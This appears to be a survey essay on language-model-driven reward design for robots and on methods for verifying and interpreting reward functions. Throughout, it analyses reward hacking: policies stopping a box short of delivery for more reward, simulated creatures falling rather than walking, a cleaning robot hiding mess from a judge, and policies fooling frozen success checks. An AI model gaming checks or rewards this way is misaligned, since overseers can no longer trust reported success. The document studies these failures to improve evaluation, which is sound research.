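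Under the same code, the humanoid can score more by leaving the box just short of the destination than by delivering it. A box at rest 11 centimetres away receives about 0.24 points a step from the terms for distance, stopping and steady orientation, whatever the humanoid does. With a discount factor of 0.98, this adds up to about 12 points in a long episode, while success gives 8 points and ends the episode. In a rollout that Lee and colleagues print, the box stopped close to its destination and stayed there from step 312 until the episode ran out at step 499. The terms in that rollout's log have different names from those in this code, so the policy may have learned from another candidate with a similar flaw.

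The revised package reward, which made pushing depend on both hands, has a less obvious problem. Its "bilateral contact" score depends mainly on how far each hand is from a single point at the centre of the box's rear face, and does not measure contact. The score falls by a factor of exp(−5·d) at a distance of d metres. Two palms placed flat on the box, each 20 centimetres from the centre, score only about 0.36, which is less than two hands hovering together near the centre would score. The formula therefore rewards moving both hands towards the same spot rather than the firm two-handed push that the name suggests.

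Other faults would be hard to foresee from the code. In basketball, a reader could notice that catching and throwing both earn rewards, but Lee and colleagues learned from the trained robots that catching kept the policy from exploring throwing. Squat jumps are also hard to foresee, because a reward for forward speed does not specify a gait.

In an early rollout of the charger task, the robot arm picked up the charger, carried it to the socket and held it there until time ran out. The frames showed where the robot had stopped, and the log showed that the position term had levelled off at about 0.72. Using both, GPT-5 concluded that the reward gave the arm too little incentive to push the charger in.

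The accompanying revision notes would have misled a human reader. They describe a different failure, in which the arm aligned the charger far from the socket, and a constant being cut from 200 to 20. In the printed code, the corresponding constant was already 20, and the change is a new term that rises steeply over the last centimetre. Lee and colleagues may have combined material from different candidates, which is another reason to store each reward with its own notes and rollouts.

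## Who checks the result when a model also writes the test of success?

In Eureka, RF-Agent and R2E, a language model wrote the reward functions, but people wrote the fitness function that ranked them. For the cabinet task, that function only tested whether the drawer was open by more than 39 centimetres. Anyone can check a test like that, and the language model could not change it. Some newer systems replace the human-written test with people judging videos, a model judging them (as RDA does when it chooses between rewards), or a test written by a model.

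### People as the fitness function

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) argue in *REvolve* that written fitness functions pose a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone who could write a good one could just as easily write a good reward. This argument is too strong for opening a drawer, where success can be defined in one line but a robot can hardly learn from that line alone. It is more convincing for driving, their main example, because people recognise good driving without being able to define it exactly.

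In one search, GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions in each of seven generations. Human evaluators compared the trained policies in pairs, using video clips of 30 to 40 seconds, and ticked boxes for what they found satisfactory or in need of improvement. The Elo system, which ranks chess players by their results against each other, converted the comparisons into fitness scores. GPT-4's next prompt included the ticked boxes. Each generation needed ten evaluators with 20 pairs each, or at most four and a half hours of watching in total. Training one generation for the driving task took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors, much longer than watching the clips.

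For the final comparison, Hazra and colleagues recruited evaluators who had taken no part in the search. REvolve's driving policy scored 1,575, against 1,586 for a human driver and 1,499 for a version of Eureka that also used human feedback. On the usual Elo scale, an evaluator would prefer the human driver to REvolve's policy in about 52% of comparisons, and REvolve's policy to Eureka's in about 61%.

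Hazra and colleagues also trained policies on the same reward in denser traffic. Episodes lasted an average of 135 of a possible 1,000 steps, while the human driver completed all 1,000. The researchers suspect that the policy's vision sometimes missed oncoming cars. Evaluators can judge only what a clip shows, and half a minute of driving in one environment reveals little about driving in another. Outsiders also cannot inspect the evaluators' criteria as they could a formula, although a team can publish the evaluators' choices and comments.

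### A model that writes its own metrics

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, present LEARN-Opt, a search in which a language model ranks the candidate reward functions. The user supplies a description of the robot and a one-sentence objective. The model writes eight candidate rewards, and a simulator trains a policy on each and records its movements as tables of numbers. The model then reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a metric. It writes one function to compute the metric from the tables and another to rank the candidates. The program first tries out each function on sample data to catch code that crashes. The model repeats this process to produce three "analysers", each of which votes for a candidate. The majority choice is the basis for eight variations, and the search runs for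 five rounds.

Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each of five simulated tasks with the small model GPT-4.1 nano. They then used every final reward to train policies with four new random seeds, and scored the policies with metrics they had written themselves.

| Task and human-written metric | Default reward | Eureka, best of ten | Eureka, average | LEARN-Opt, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, average |
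|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 | 5.02 | 3.40 | 5.59 |
| Hover a quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Run, four-legged Ant: speed | 7.04 | 7.82 | 5.55 | 8.07 | 5.30 |
| Run, humanoid: speed | 5.79 | 5.90 | 3.99 | 5.42 | 4.46 |
| Open a cabinet: share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

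LEARN-Opt's best reward beats the simulator's default on four of the five tasks and Eureka's best on three. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that a search can match Eureka without human-defined metrics. But they used their own metrics to find the best of LEARN-Opt's ten rewards. Without such metrics, a user who picked one of the ten at random would do worse on average than with the default reward on every task. When Cardenoso and Caarls gave LEARN-Opt their metrics during the search, the average improved on four of the five tasks. Ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01.

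People also contributed through the task descriptions, which Cardenoso and Caarls adapted from existing documentation and the simulator's source code. The pole-balancing description defines upright as a pole angle of zero. The researchers' own metric for that task is the average squared difference between the angle and zero, so the description comes close to stating the metric.

The analysers are at least easy to inspect, because they are short programs and a metric can be simpler than a reward, since no policy has to learn from it. If each of the three analysers chose correctly 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. But one model writes all three from the same description, so they may well contain the same misreading of it, which would make the vote less reliable.

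### Coding agents that build the test on real robots

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley that extends this automation to physical robots. Its coding agents are language models that can edit files, run programs and read the results. The system has eight stations, each with two robot arms, a computer and an agent.

In the first stage, agents write code that limits the robot's movements, returns the scene to a starting state and checks for success. People supply a few minutes of recordings labelled as successes or failures and give feedback on the code. They also set targets for speed, precision (the share of passes that are real successes) and recall (the share of real successes that pass). To check whether a zip tie is fastened, the agent's code outlines the head and the strap in two camera views and checks that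 the strap goes through the head in both. It uses two views because an unfastened tie can look fastened in a single view. For pushing a pin into a hole, the check combines camera images with the depth of insertion and the force on the gripper.

Xiao and colleagues evaluated the zip-tie check on a held-out set of labelled images. The agent could not train on these images or change how the score was computed, but it could study failures. If those included failures on the held-out set, the agent could tune the thresholds to that set, and the final score would overstate how well the check works on new images.

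In the second stage, the agents can use the check but can no longer edit it. They read research papers, change the training code, run the robot and copy successful ideas from one another, aiming for 50 consecutive successes. They need no approval for individual commands, and the robots run unattended. The robots have a limit on grip force so that a bad contact causes a stall instead of damage.

Freezing the check prevents tampering, but it also preserves any mistakes in it. When the agents use reinforcement learning, the check serves as both the reward function that trains the policy and the fitness function that ranks it by success rate. A policy that learned to fool the check would therefore also rise in the ranking.

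### What 99% success means

Xiao and colleagues report that the agents developed policies with a 99% success rate on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting a zip tie. The project page for NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* gives this figure as "pass@8", meaning the robot has up to eight tries. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on 44% of single tries would reach 99% within eight. Xiao and colleagues point out that the tries are not independent, because the policy can respond to its last failure, and they count such recovery as part of the skill. Counting recovery is reasonable for a pin that the robot can pick up again, but less so where a failed try would damage the part.

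Fifty successes in a row also leave some doubt about whether a policy is reliable. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time has about an 8% chance of passing that test once, but a 55% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. One chart on NVIDIA's project page tracks the agents' best success rates so far, averaged over the team, during about three hours of work on pin insertion. Repeated testing can raise a best-so-far score but never lower it. The largest labelled gain on the chart, 12.5 percentage points, is marked "Re-evaluate". If this means that agents simply ran the test again, repetition raised the score more than any labelled change to the training did.

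The experiments also show how much simulation can leave out. In a task called Push-T, the robot slides a T-shaped block into a target position. Xiao and colleagues tested agents based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. All three solved the task in simulation by writing control programs, the first two within about two hours, but two failed on the real robot. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures to friction, contact and robot dynamics that vary between trials and machines. A hardware test includes these effects, but its success check has to infer the block's position from cameras.

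### Fourteen waves of experiments

An agent that runs many experiments can also influence what they test. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) documents more than 70 experiments, run in fourteen waves, on a simulated four-legged robot. A person gave brief instructions, such as to tune two learning methods or consult public code for walking on rough terrain. The agent, Claude, did most of the other work, which included editing reward weights, borrowing four reward terms from the public code, starting and stopping runs, and choosing the follow-up experiments.

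The simulator kept freezing on terrain with boxes and stairs, so the agent switched to a smoother mixture of bumps and slopes. This was sensible, since nobody could compare rewards until runs finished, but it also made the test easier. In the best run, 97% of episodes on this stair-free terrain lasted to the time limit without a fall. Khandelwal and Gupta report the change, but a reader who saw only the final figures would not know about it.

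Khandelwal and Gupta also record a case in which reward rose while performance fell. In experiment 66, the agent raised the two weights for following the commanded motion from 7 and 3.5 to 8 and 4. Total reward rose from 153.4 to 174.1, but the robot's velocity error grew from 0.263 to 0.282. Both weights grew by a factor of 8/7, and multiplying 153.4 by that factor gives 175.3, so the change of scale explains almost the whole increase. They therefore compare runs by velocity error, which does not depend on the weights.

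The paper contains no link to the archive, so an outsider has to work from its tables, which are detailed enough to correct one of its conclusions. Khandelwal and Gupta say that moderate penalties help and aggressive ones hurt. Their example of aggressive settings includes weights of −10 for body height and orientation, but the best configuration uses the same two weights. The early failure with the aggressive settings must have had another cause, perhaps the contact penalty or the tracking rewards, which also differed.

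Khandelwal and Gupta say that they reproduced the best result five times, but they name only three runs. Two of these have the same reward and velocity error to the last printed digit, as they would if they shared a random seed. Checking whether they did would require the logs. Repeating a run with the same seed confirms that the software is consistent but does not show how much the result depends on chance.

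### When most passes are false

Even a check that is right about 98% of the time can mislead a search if few candidates are any good. Suppose a search trains 400 policies, as many as Eureka did for each task, and 1% of them can do the task. Suppose also that the check passes every policy that can do it and wrongly passes 2% of the others. It then passes the 4 good policies and about 8 of the 396 bad ones, so two thirds of the passes are false. In general, the share of passes that are real is

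b / (b + (1 − b)·f)

where b is the share of candidates that truly succeed and f is the share of failures that the check wrongly passes. With b at 1% and f at 2%, the result is 34%. With b at 50%, it is 98%. The same check may therefore be reliable late in a search, when many candidates work, and unreliable at the start or on a hard task.

This affects precision targets like those in ENPIRE. A check with these error rates has a precision of 98% when half the labelled examples are successes, but only 34% in a search where 1% of candidates succeed. For 90% precision in that search, the false-positive rate f would have to be about 0.11%. If a check makes no mistakes on n independent failures, the 95% upper limit for f is about 3/n, so a team would need about 2,700 labelled failures to show that f is this low. A few minutes of recordings contain far fewer separate attempts.

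If the errors are random, repeating the test removes most false passes. Requiring two passes cuts f from 2% to 0.04%, or an average of 0.16 false passes among the 396 bad policies. But a behaviour that exploits a flaw in the test will usually pass every time. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) gives an example from Karl Sims's work on simulated creatures, whose bodies and movements both evolved. Sims wanted them to walk, so he rewarded forward motion, but early attempts produced tall, rigid bodies that moved forward by falling over or somersaulting. The fitness function measured their motion correctly, so repeating the test would not have helped.

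A search also builds new candidates from those that score well. Once one candidate exploits a flaw, its descendants are likely to do so too, and the share of false passes can grow each round. According to Lehman, experimenters usually fix the fitness function after seeing the exploit, but the fix can allow another one. They rarely report these episodes, so how often they happen is unknown. Experimenters can only make the fix if somebody notices that the creatures fall instead of walking, and a fully automated search may have nobody watching.

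### Held-out tests and spot checks

A supporter of automated testing can reply that it does not matter who wrote the first test if someone independent applies a second. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robots that improve from experience. Development tests may guide the search, but the team then freezes the candidates and evaluates them with a hidden test whose results are never used in the search.

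Evidence from software suggests that held-out tests can catch failures that validation tests miss. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, one generated program passed 97% of the validation tests and none of the held-out tests. Deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, features that worked separately failed when the held-out tests combined them, so these tests are useful even when there is no deliberate exploit. Held-out tests are harder to create for robots, because each new case may need a different object or scene as well as more robot time.

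Human spot checks can take little time if an automatic check comes first. In the example with 400 policies, a person would have to watch only the 12 that passed, which would take 24 minutes at three 40-second clips each. But someone has to watch in every round to stop false passes from shaping later candidates. Viewers will also miss any good policy that the check rejected, and they can be fooled. Lehman gives the example of a cleaning robot that hides the mess under a rug because its judge takes only a quick look at the room.

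Confirming a high success rate on hardware takes longer. To show with 95% confidence that a policy succeeds at least 99% of the time, a team needs about 300 attempts without a failure. At one minute per attempt, that takes five hours of robot time, and a person has to watch if the count is to be independent of the automatic check. The result applies only to that policy under the tested conditions, which is one reason teams also put alarms on deployed robots. If the team revises the policy after it fails, the test is no longer concealed, and the next version needs a new one.

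Some independent checks take little work because other people have already written the test. For a set of simulated household tasks, Xiao and colleagues used the benchmark's own function to determine whether the agent's program had succeeded. They ran the program once per episode and removed the commands for resetting the scene or looking up the true positions of objects.

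## Which methods help people understand a reward function?

A person can find out what a reward function favours by running it on chosen inputs, which takes a fraction of a second and doesn't require training the robot. Testing a trained robot shows whether it succeeds, but not what its reward favours.

### Running the code on chosen inputs

The simplest method is to plot each reward term against the quantity it uses. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, print a reward that shows why this is worth doing. A language model wrote it for Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, by studying recordings of an expert controller and of worse ones. The code refers to the robot's measurements only by number. According to a comment, it gives a "strong bonus for negative values" of features 0 and 1, because these are typically negative in the expert's recordings. Three terms use feature 0.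 If x is its value, they add up to

2·min(0, x) − 2·max(0, x) − 0.5·max(0, −x)

which is 2.5·x when x is negative and −2·x when it is positive. A plot of this sum peaks at zero and falls on both sides, more steeply on the negative side. The robot loses 2.5 points at −1 and only 2 points at 1, so the supposed bonus is a penalty. A reader can easily miss this in the code, because min(0, x) does pick out the negative values but also keeps their sign. Robots trained on GRACE's Hopper rewards still reached an average score of 2,143, against 2,212 for robots trained on the simulator's own reward. If the printed code is the reward behind that score, the mistake did little harm.

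The range of a plot can affect which reward terms look important. Over the first 5 centimetres of the cabinet task, Eureka's drawer term looks similar to the other terms, but it is much larger than them by the time the drawer is open. A sensible range covers the states in recorded rollouts and others that the robot could reach but has not reached yet. Plots of single terms also miss interactions. They would reveal both mistakes in Eureka's Shadow hand reward, but not that a dropped block can earn more reward than a held one, because that depends on three parts of the formula together.

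Whole trajectories can reveal such interactions. Reward functions can be checked with unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers use on code. A tester writes two short sequences of states, decides which should earn the higher return, and runs the reward function on both. For the humanoid's package task, one sequence could end with the box at its destination and the other with the box at rest 11 centimetres short. The first reward that Lee and colleagues printed would fail this test, because stopping short can earn more than delivery. A test with both feet in the air would also have shown that the "penalty for jumping" did not measure jumping.

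These tests have to follow the simulator's rules about when an episode ends, or the returns will be wrong. They also cover only the faults somebody thought of. Their main advantage is that the tester has to write down what the robot should do.

### Logging terms and removing them

A program can also log how much each term contributes to the return during training. The obvious figure is the term's share of the total, but it can mislead. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point a step for staying upright and up to 100 points an episode for progress. Once it has learned not to fall, every 500-step rollout includes 500 points for staying upright. If progress averages 50 points, the upright term supplies 91% of the return. Yet it no longer distinguishes one rollout from another, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy according to such differences. A more useful figure is

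share of term i = Cov(Gᵢ, G) / Var(G)

where G is the return of a rollout and Gᵢ is the part that comes from term i. Var(G) measures how much the return varies between rollouts, and Cov(Gᵢ, G) measures how far the two vary together. The shares of all terms add up to 1. In this example the upright term has a share of 0 and the progress term a share of 1. Earlier in training, when the robot makes no progress and falls after varying numbers of steps, the shares are the other way round, so a single log from the end of training would hide what the upright term did.

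The shares describe only the rollouts in the log. A large penalty for hitting a person has a share of zero if the simulator contains no people.

Removing a term and retraining is the only one of these tests that shows what the term does to the policy. For a reward with six terms, a team would train on the full reward and on six versions that each lack one term. With three random seeds each, that takes 21 training runs, about a quarter of the number already used in a search with 80 candidates. If two terms do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, so a team could wrongly conclude that both are useless, even though the robot fails when both are removed. Testing all 15 pairs of terms would solve this problem but take another 45 runs. The results also apply only to the algorithm and settings used.

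### Comparing two rewards

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with human ones by plain correlation, which shaping can change to almost any value. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a measure that removes the effect of shaping. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward R to a canonical form:

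C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + 𝔼[γ·R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ·R(S, A, S′)]

Here s, a and s′ are the state, action and next state of one step. The capital letters S, S′ and A stand for states and an action picked independently at random, and 𝔼 is the average over these picks. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the reward for the step, but it also subtracts Φ(s) from the average of R(s, A, S′), which the formula takes away, so the two cancel. The γΦ(s′) that shaping adds cancels in the same way. The distance between two rewards is then

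D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the Pearson correlation between their canonical forms over a chosen sample of steps. D is 0 when one canonical form rises exactly in line with the other and 1 when it falls exactly in line with it.

Suppose a block is either on or off its target, and a robot earns 1 point for every step that ends with the block on target. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Suppose we then add shaping with a potential Φ that is 0 when the block is off target and −10 when it is on target.

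| Step | Plain reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off target, stays off | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Off target, moves on | 1 | −8 | 0.5 |
| On target, moves off | 0 | 10 | −0.5 |
| On target, stays on | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

With both states equally likely, the shaped reward averages −4 for steps that start off target, 6 for steps that start on target, and 1 overall. Its canonical value for moving the block onto the target is therefore −8 + 0.9·6 − (−4) − 0.9·1 = 0.5.

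The shaped reward and the original favour the same behaviour, and their EPIC distance is zero, although the plain correlation between them is −0.62. The shaped reward seems to punish success because the robot loses 8 points when the block reaches the target and gains 10 when the block leaves. But a block that stays on target earns 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 points in discounted return, while one that leaves and comes back forever earns about 14.7.

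The canonical form makes less difference to much of the reward code that searches produce. If a reward depends only on the state at the end of a step, its average over random next states is the same from every starting state. The formula then only subtracts a constant, which doesn't affect a correlation. The same is true if the reward also includes a penalty on the action. For such rewards, EPIC is the plain correlation over a chosen sample of steps and has the same weaknesses. For example, if x is the drawer opening, the rewards x and exp(20·x) would be 0.35 apart even though they rank every drawer position in the same order.

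Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze by training reward networks in four ways and measuring how far each was from the true reward. Two networks had distances of 0.04 and 0.07, and agents trained on them scored −5.5 and −5.6 on the true reward, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. The other two had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their agents scored −27 and −31. EPIC predicted these results without training a policy. In a simpler task, a rough calculation of the distances took 17 seconds.

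EPIC failed on Mirage, a reward that Gleave and colleagues designed to defeat it. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except at a remote spot where the agent earns more than at the goal. Agents trained on it scored −30. Yet the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was only 0.02 when the sampled steps came from random movement, which rarely reaches the spot, and almost zero when they came from an expert. A mixture of random and expert steps covered more of the maze and gave a distance of 0.40. Reward hacking often happens in places like this, which are missing from samples of ordinary behaviour.

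The measure also comes with a guarantee. If D is the distance between rewards A and B, then a robot that follows the best policy for B loses at most

16·K·‖A‖·D/(1 − γ)

of its return under A. ‖A‖ is a measure of the size of A's rewards, and K is large if the best policies often take steps that are rare in the sample. The guarantee is weak in practice. Suppose every reward is 1 or −1, so that ‖A‖ is at least 1, and K has its lowest possible value of 1. No policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), so the formula adds information only when D is below 1/8. For a real robot K would be far larger.

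### Taking the environment into account

EPIC combines states at random, so it may evaluate a reward on impossible steps, such as an arm jumping across a table in a twelfth of a second. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), Wulfe and colleagues object that a learned reward gives inaccurate values for steps outside its training data. Their measure, DARD, instead takes next states from a model of the environment. Reward code has no training data, but a term like exp(20·x) can also produce extreme values for inputs that never occur. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes another problem with random sampling. Some of the shaping can remain in EPIC's canonical form, equal to γ times the difference between the average potentials of S and S′. This remainder is zero if S and S′ come from the same distribution.

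Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, treat more rewards as equivalent. In a given environment, a policy's expected return depends only on the average reward over the possible next states. A designer could therefore move reward from one possible outcome of an action to another without changing which policy is best, as long as the average stayed the same. STARC removes this difference as well as shaping. One of its canonical forms is

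c(R)(s, a) = 𝔼[R(s, a, S′) + γ·V(S′)] − V(s)

where V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy and S′ is the next state that the environment produces. This is the amount by which taking action a once beats following the fixed policy throughout. STARC then divides each canonical reward by its size and measures how far apart the two are.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance between two reward functions limits how much return a robot can lose by optimising one instead of the other, and that a large distance guarantees that some loss is possible. They show that EPIC guarantees neither under their definition of loss, which covers all pairs of policies, not just the best ones. In their experiments, STARC also tracked the worst-case loss more closely than EPIC and DARD did. However, a STARC distance applies to only one environment, so a team that changes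 the friction in its simulator may need to recalculate it. This is unavoidable because, as Gleave and colleagues point out, no distance can guarantee a loss in every environment. For example, all policies earn the same if the next state is random whatever the robot does.

EPIC, DARD and STARC all need a second reward to compare against. A reward found by search might be compared with a human-written one, but a large distance does not show which of the two is wrong or where they differ. The measures may be more useful during the search itself. Gleave and colleagues suggest clustering learned rewards by distance. A reviewer could do the same with Eureka's 400 candidates and read one reward from each cluster.

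### From saliency maps to simpler equivalents

In an early attempt to interpret learned rewards, Michaud and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to reproduce rewards they already knew, so that they could tell when a network had learned the wrong rule. In one grid world, the agent earns a point for covering a goal square, which may be in either of two corners. They computed a saliency map, which shows how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in each pixel. The output depended almost entirely on the picture after the agent's step. This was odd because the agent hides the goal when it covers it, so computing the true reward also requires the picture from before the step.

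Using the map to decide where to look, they guessed that the network output 1 whenever no goal was visible, and confirmed this with artificial pictures, which they call counterfactual inputs. With no goal in the grid, the output was close to 1. With two goals, one of which the agent had just covered, it was close to 0 when it should have been 1. With many goals, it was negative.

Knowing the rule was not enough to predict the policy, though. In a new version of the grid with goals in both corners, the network's outputs were wrong, but agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The output was near 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so the agents still had a reason to reach a goal. Similarly, a reward network for the video game Seaquest relied mostly on the score display. When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the network's output became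 much noisier, but agents trained on it still scored 540, compared with 934 for agents trained on the true reward.

They concluded that these tools treat every change in output as equally important. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 changes every output but not the best policy. A small change that swaps the rewards of the two best states, however, can change the best policy completely. They suggested that measures like EPIC could be a starting point for better tools.

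Jenner and Gleave followed this suggestion two years later. Their program looks for the simplest reward that differs from the original only by shaping, and plots that instead of the original. It represents the potential Φ as a small neural network or a table and adjusts it to minimise a measure of the reward's complexity. One measure is the average size of the reward, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards. The program only needs to evaluate the original reward, so it would work on rewards written as code as well as on neural networks.

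In the block example, minimising the average size changes the shaped reward to −0.53 when the block stays off target, 0.53 when it stays on target, and 0 when it moves onto or off the target. This differs from both rewards in the table, but it is easy to read, and it no longer looks as if the robot should leave the target.

Jenner and Gleave tested the method on 10-by-10 grids with a reward of 1 at a goal square. When they disguised this reward by adding shaping, either random or based on distance to the goal, the method recovered something close to the original. It also simplified rewards that networks had learned for mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, but those rewards remained noisy. Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise shows real errors in the learned rewards, because the method did remove shaping added to the true reward in the same task. In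 the grid worlds, most learned rewards remained hard to understand even after preprocessing. Jenner and Gleave judged these results from plots and did not test how well readers understood the rewards.

Preprocessing simplifies a reward without changing its best policy, but a robot may learn much better from one version than from the other. Jenner and Gleave acknowledge this. It matters more for rewards found by automated search, because the search selects them for how well robots learn from them. Preprocessing such a reward would help readers see what behaviour it favours, but would hide much of the reason the search kept it.

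Reward design can also aim for simplicity from the start. Jenner and Gleave mention a 2021 method by Devidze and colleagues that balances sparseness, which makes a reward easier to explain, against ease of training. Eureka, RF-Agent, R2E and EvoNav select rewards without considering simplicity. They could consider it with little extra effort by choosing the reward with the fewest terms whenever the differences between the leading candidates' scores could be due to chance.

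### Recovering code from demonstrations

GRACE, the program that produced the Hopper reward, learns rewards from demonstrations. It uses a language model to write them as code instead of storing them in a neural network. Unlike Eureka, GRACE needs no task description or fitness function.

A candidate reward r scores well if it gives high values to states from expert recordings and low values to others. For each state, GRACE computes

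D = exp(r)/(exp(r) + π)

where π is the probability that the current policy would take the recorded action. With π at 0.5, a reward of 2 gives a D of 0.94 and a reward of −2 gives 0.21. The candidate's fitness is the average of log D over expert states plus the average of log(1 − D) over the others. The language model receives the states on which a candidate did worst and revises the code, and the program keeps the fittest candidates. It can then train a policy on the best reward and add that policy's recordings to the bad examples, which exposes loopholes that the earlier recordings did not contain.

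Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 puzzles in a grid world called BabyAI. With eight expert recordings per puzzle, its rewards ranked every expert state above the others, including in recordings held back from the search. An agent trained on one GRACE reward for many puzzles solved 92% of them, compared with 95% for an agent trained on the true reward and 31% for GAIL, a neural-network method that had 2,000 recordings per task. GRACE's lead was smaller on simulated robots, and on the humanoid it scored 5,809 and 5,921 with two different language models, below the 6,521 GAIL reached with 200 recordings. Sapora and colleagues suspect language models have trouble reasoning about long lists of numbers.

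Some recovered rewards had errors that the recordings could not reveal. In a puzzle where the agent must open two doors in a set order, GRACE often produced a reward that ignored the order. Sapora and colleagues note that adding a recording of the doors being opened in the wrong order would fix this, with the recording acting as a unit test. A person has to realise that the order matters before adding such a recording, unless a trained policy happens to open the doors in the wrong order.

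They describe the resulting code as inherently interpretable, but they evaluated the agents, not how well anyone understood the code. The Hopper reward has numbered features and a reversed comment, which suggests that readers would need to run such code as well as read it.

### What practitioners can tell from a reward

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, did test people. They wanted to help practitioners choose a reward that matches an expert's preferences, so they developed a measure called the trajectory alignment coefficient. The expert compares pairs of trajectories, and a program works out which of each pair earns the higher return under the reward. The coefficient is

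σ = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)·(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs on which the two agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y those that tie only for the expert. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In one of their examples, a self-driving car earns 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on 10% of trips averages 0.9·10 − 0.1·50 = 4 points, so it scores higher than staying parked, though most people would prefer to stay parked. The policy and the three outcomes form six pairs. The reward orders five of them as a sensible person would and reverses this one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Shaping the reward does not change the coefficient as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. Unlike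 EPIC, the coefficient does not require a second reward function.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people with reinforcement learning experience, using a version of the food-and-water world. Participants saw 12 trajectories ranked by preference, then chose between two reward functions, each shown as numbers for the combinations of hunger and thirst. A choice was correct if agents trained on that reward function did better than agents trained on the other. Without the coefficient, participants chose correctly 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than chance (50%). One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". With the coefficient, they chose correctly 93% of the time, and with an added chart of the rankings, 95%.

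The 65% is direct evidence that experienced people struggle to judge even a tiny reward by reading it, although Muslimani and colleagues had picked pairs that are easy to misjudge, such as rewards that differ in scale. Three participants still got every choice right without help. The improvement to 93% is weaker evidence of understanding, because participants could simply choose the reward with the higher coefficient. The task's own success measure determined both the preferred order of the trajectories and how well the trained agents scored, so the coefficient nearly revealed the right choice.

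In a later experiment, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 other practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone saw descriptions and pseudocode for the reward's terms, and the returns their weights gave to 15 pairs of recorded landings. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six practitioners' final rewards landed on the target pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five's.

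The standard error for those five was also 20 percentage points. Since a success rate must be between 0% and 100%, these figures mean that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four hardly ever did. One or two different outcomes would have changed the comparison considerably. Even so, four of the five specialists failed to find weights that would land the craft, although they had the pseudocode and made about 50 adjustments each.

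Neither experiment used reward code from a search, with its exponentials, products and unreliable comments. A similar experiment with robot rewards from a search would take little extra work, because every search already records its candidates' fitness scores. Researchers could show practitioners two candidates from the same search, ask which one trained the better policy, and compare their answers with the scores. They could also ask practitioners to point out any line that does not do what its comment describes.

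The table matches each method to the four abilities that "understanding a reward" can mean.

| Method | Reading what each line computes | Predicting the highest-scoring behaviour | Predicting the trained policy | Spotting errors before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting terms | Yes | For one or two quantities at a time | No | When a curve contradicts a name or comment |
| Unit tests on trajectories | No | Only among the trajectories tested | No | For faults the tester thinks of |
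| Logging term shares | No | No | Only for behaviour already in the log | Terms that have no influence |
| Removing terms and retraining | No | No | For one algorithm and its settings | Useless or harmful terms |
| EPIC, DARD and STARC | No | If a similar reward is already understood | Only through limits on lost return | If there is a trusted reward to compare with |
| Simplifying by preprocessing | No | In small tasks | No | Errors that shaping cannot explain |
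| Saliency maps and counterfactual inputs | A rough rule, for neural networks | No | No | Reliance on irrelevant inputs |
| Trajectory alignment coefficient | No | Only among the trajectories compared | Helps choose the better of two rewards | If the trajectories include the fault |
| GRACE | Replaces a network with readable code | No | No | Only through new recordings |

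## How much does the reward function reveal about the trained policy?

The main argument for studying the reward instead of the policy is that goals are simpler than the behaviour that achieves them. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives an early version of this argument, describing the reward function as the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task. If a robot hand loses a finger, the reward for turning a block stays the same, but the old policy becomes useless. Michaud and colleagues add that human goals should grow more complex only slowly, if at all, while the behaviour of capable agents could do so quickly. In that case, the advantage of studying the reward would increase over time.

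The reward function is much smaller than the policy. OpenAI's reward for the block task takes up a few lines, while even a small policy network for that task, with 22 inputs, two layers of 256 units and 20 outputs, has 76,820 parameters.

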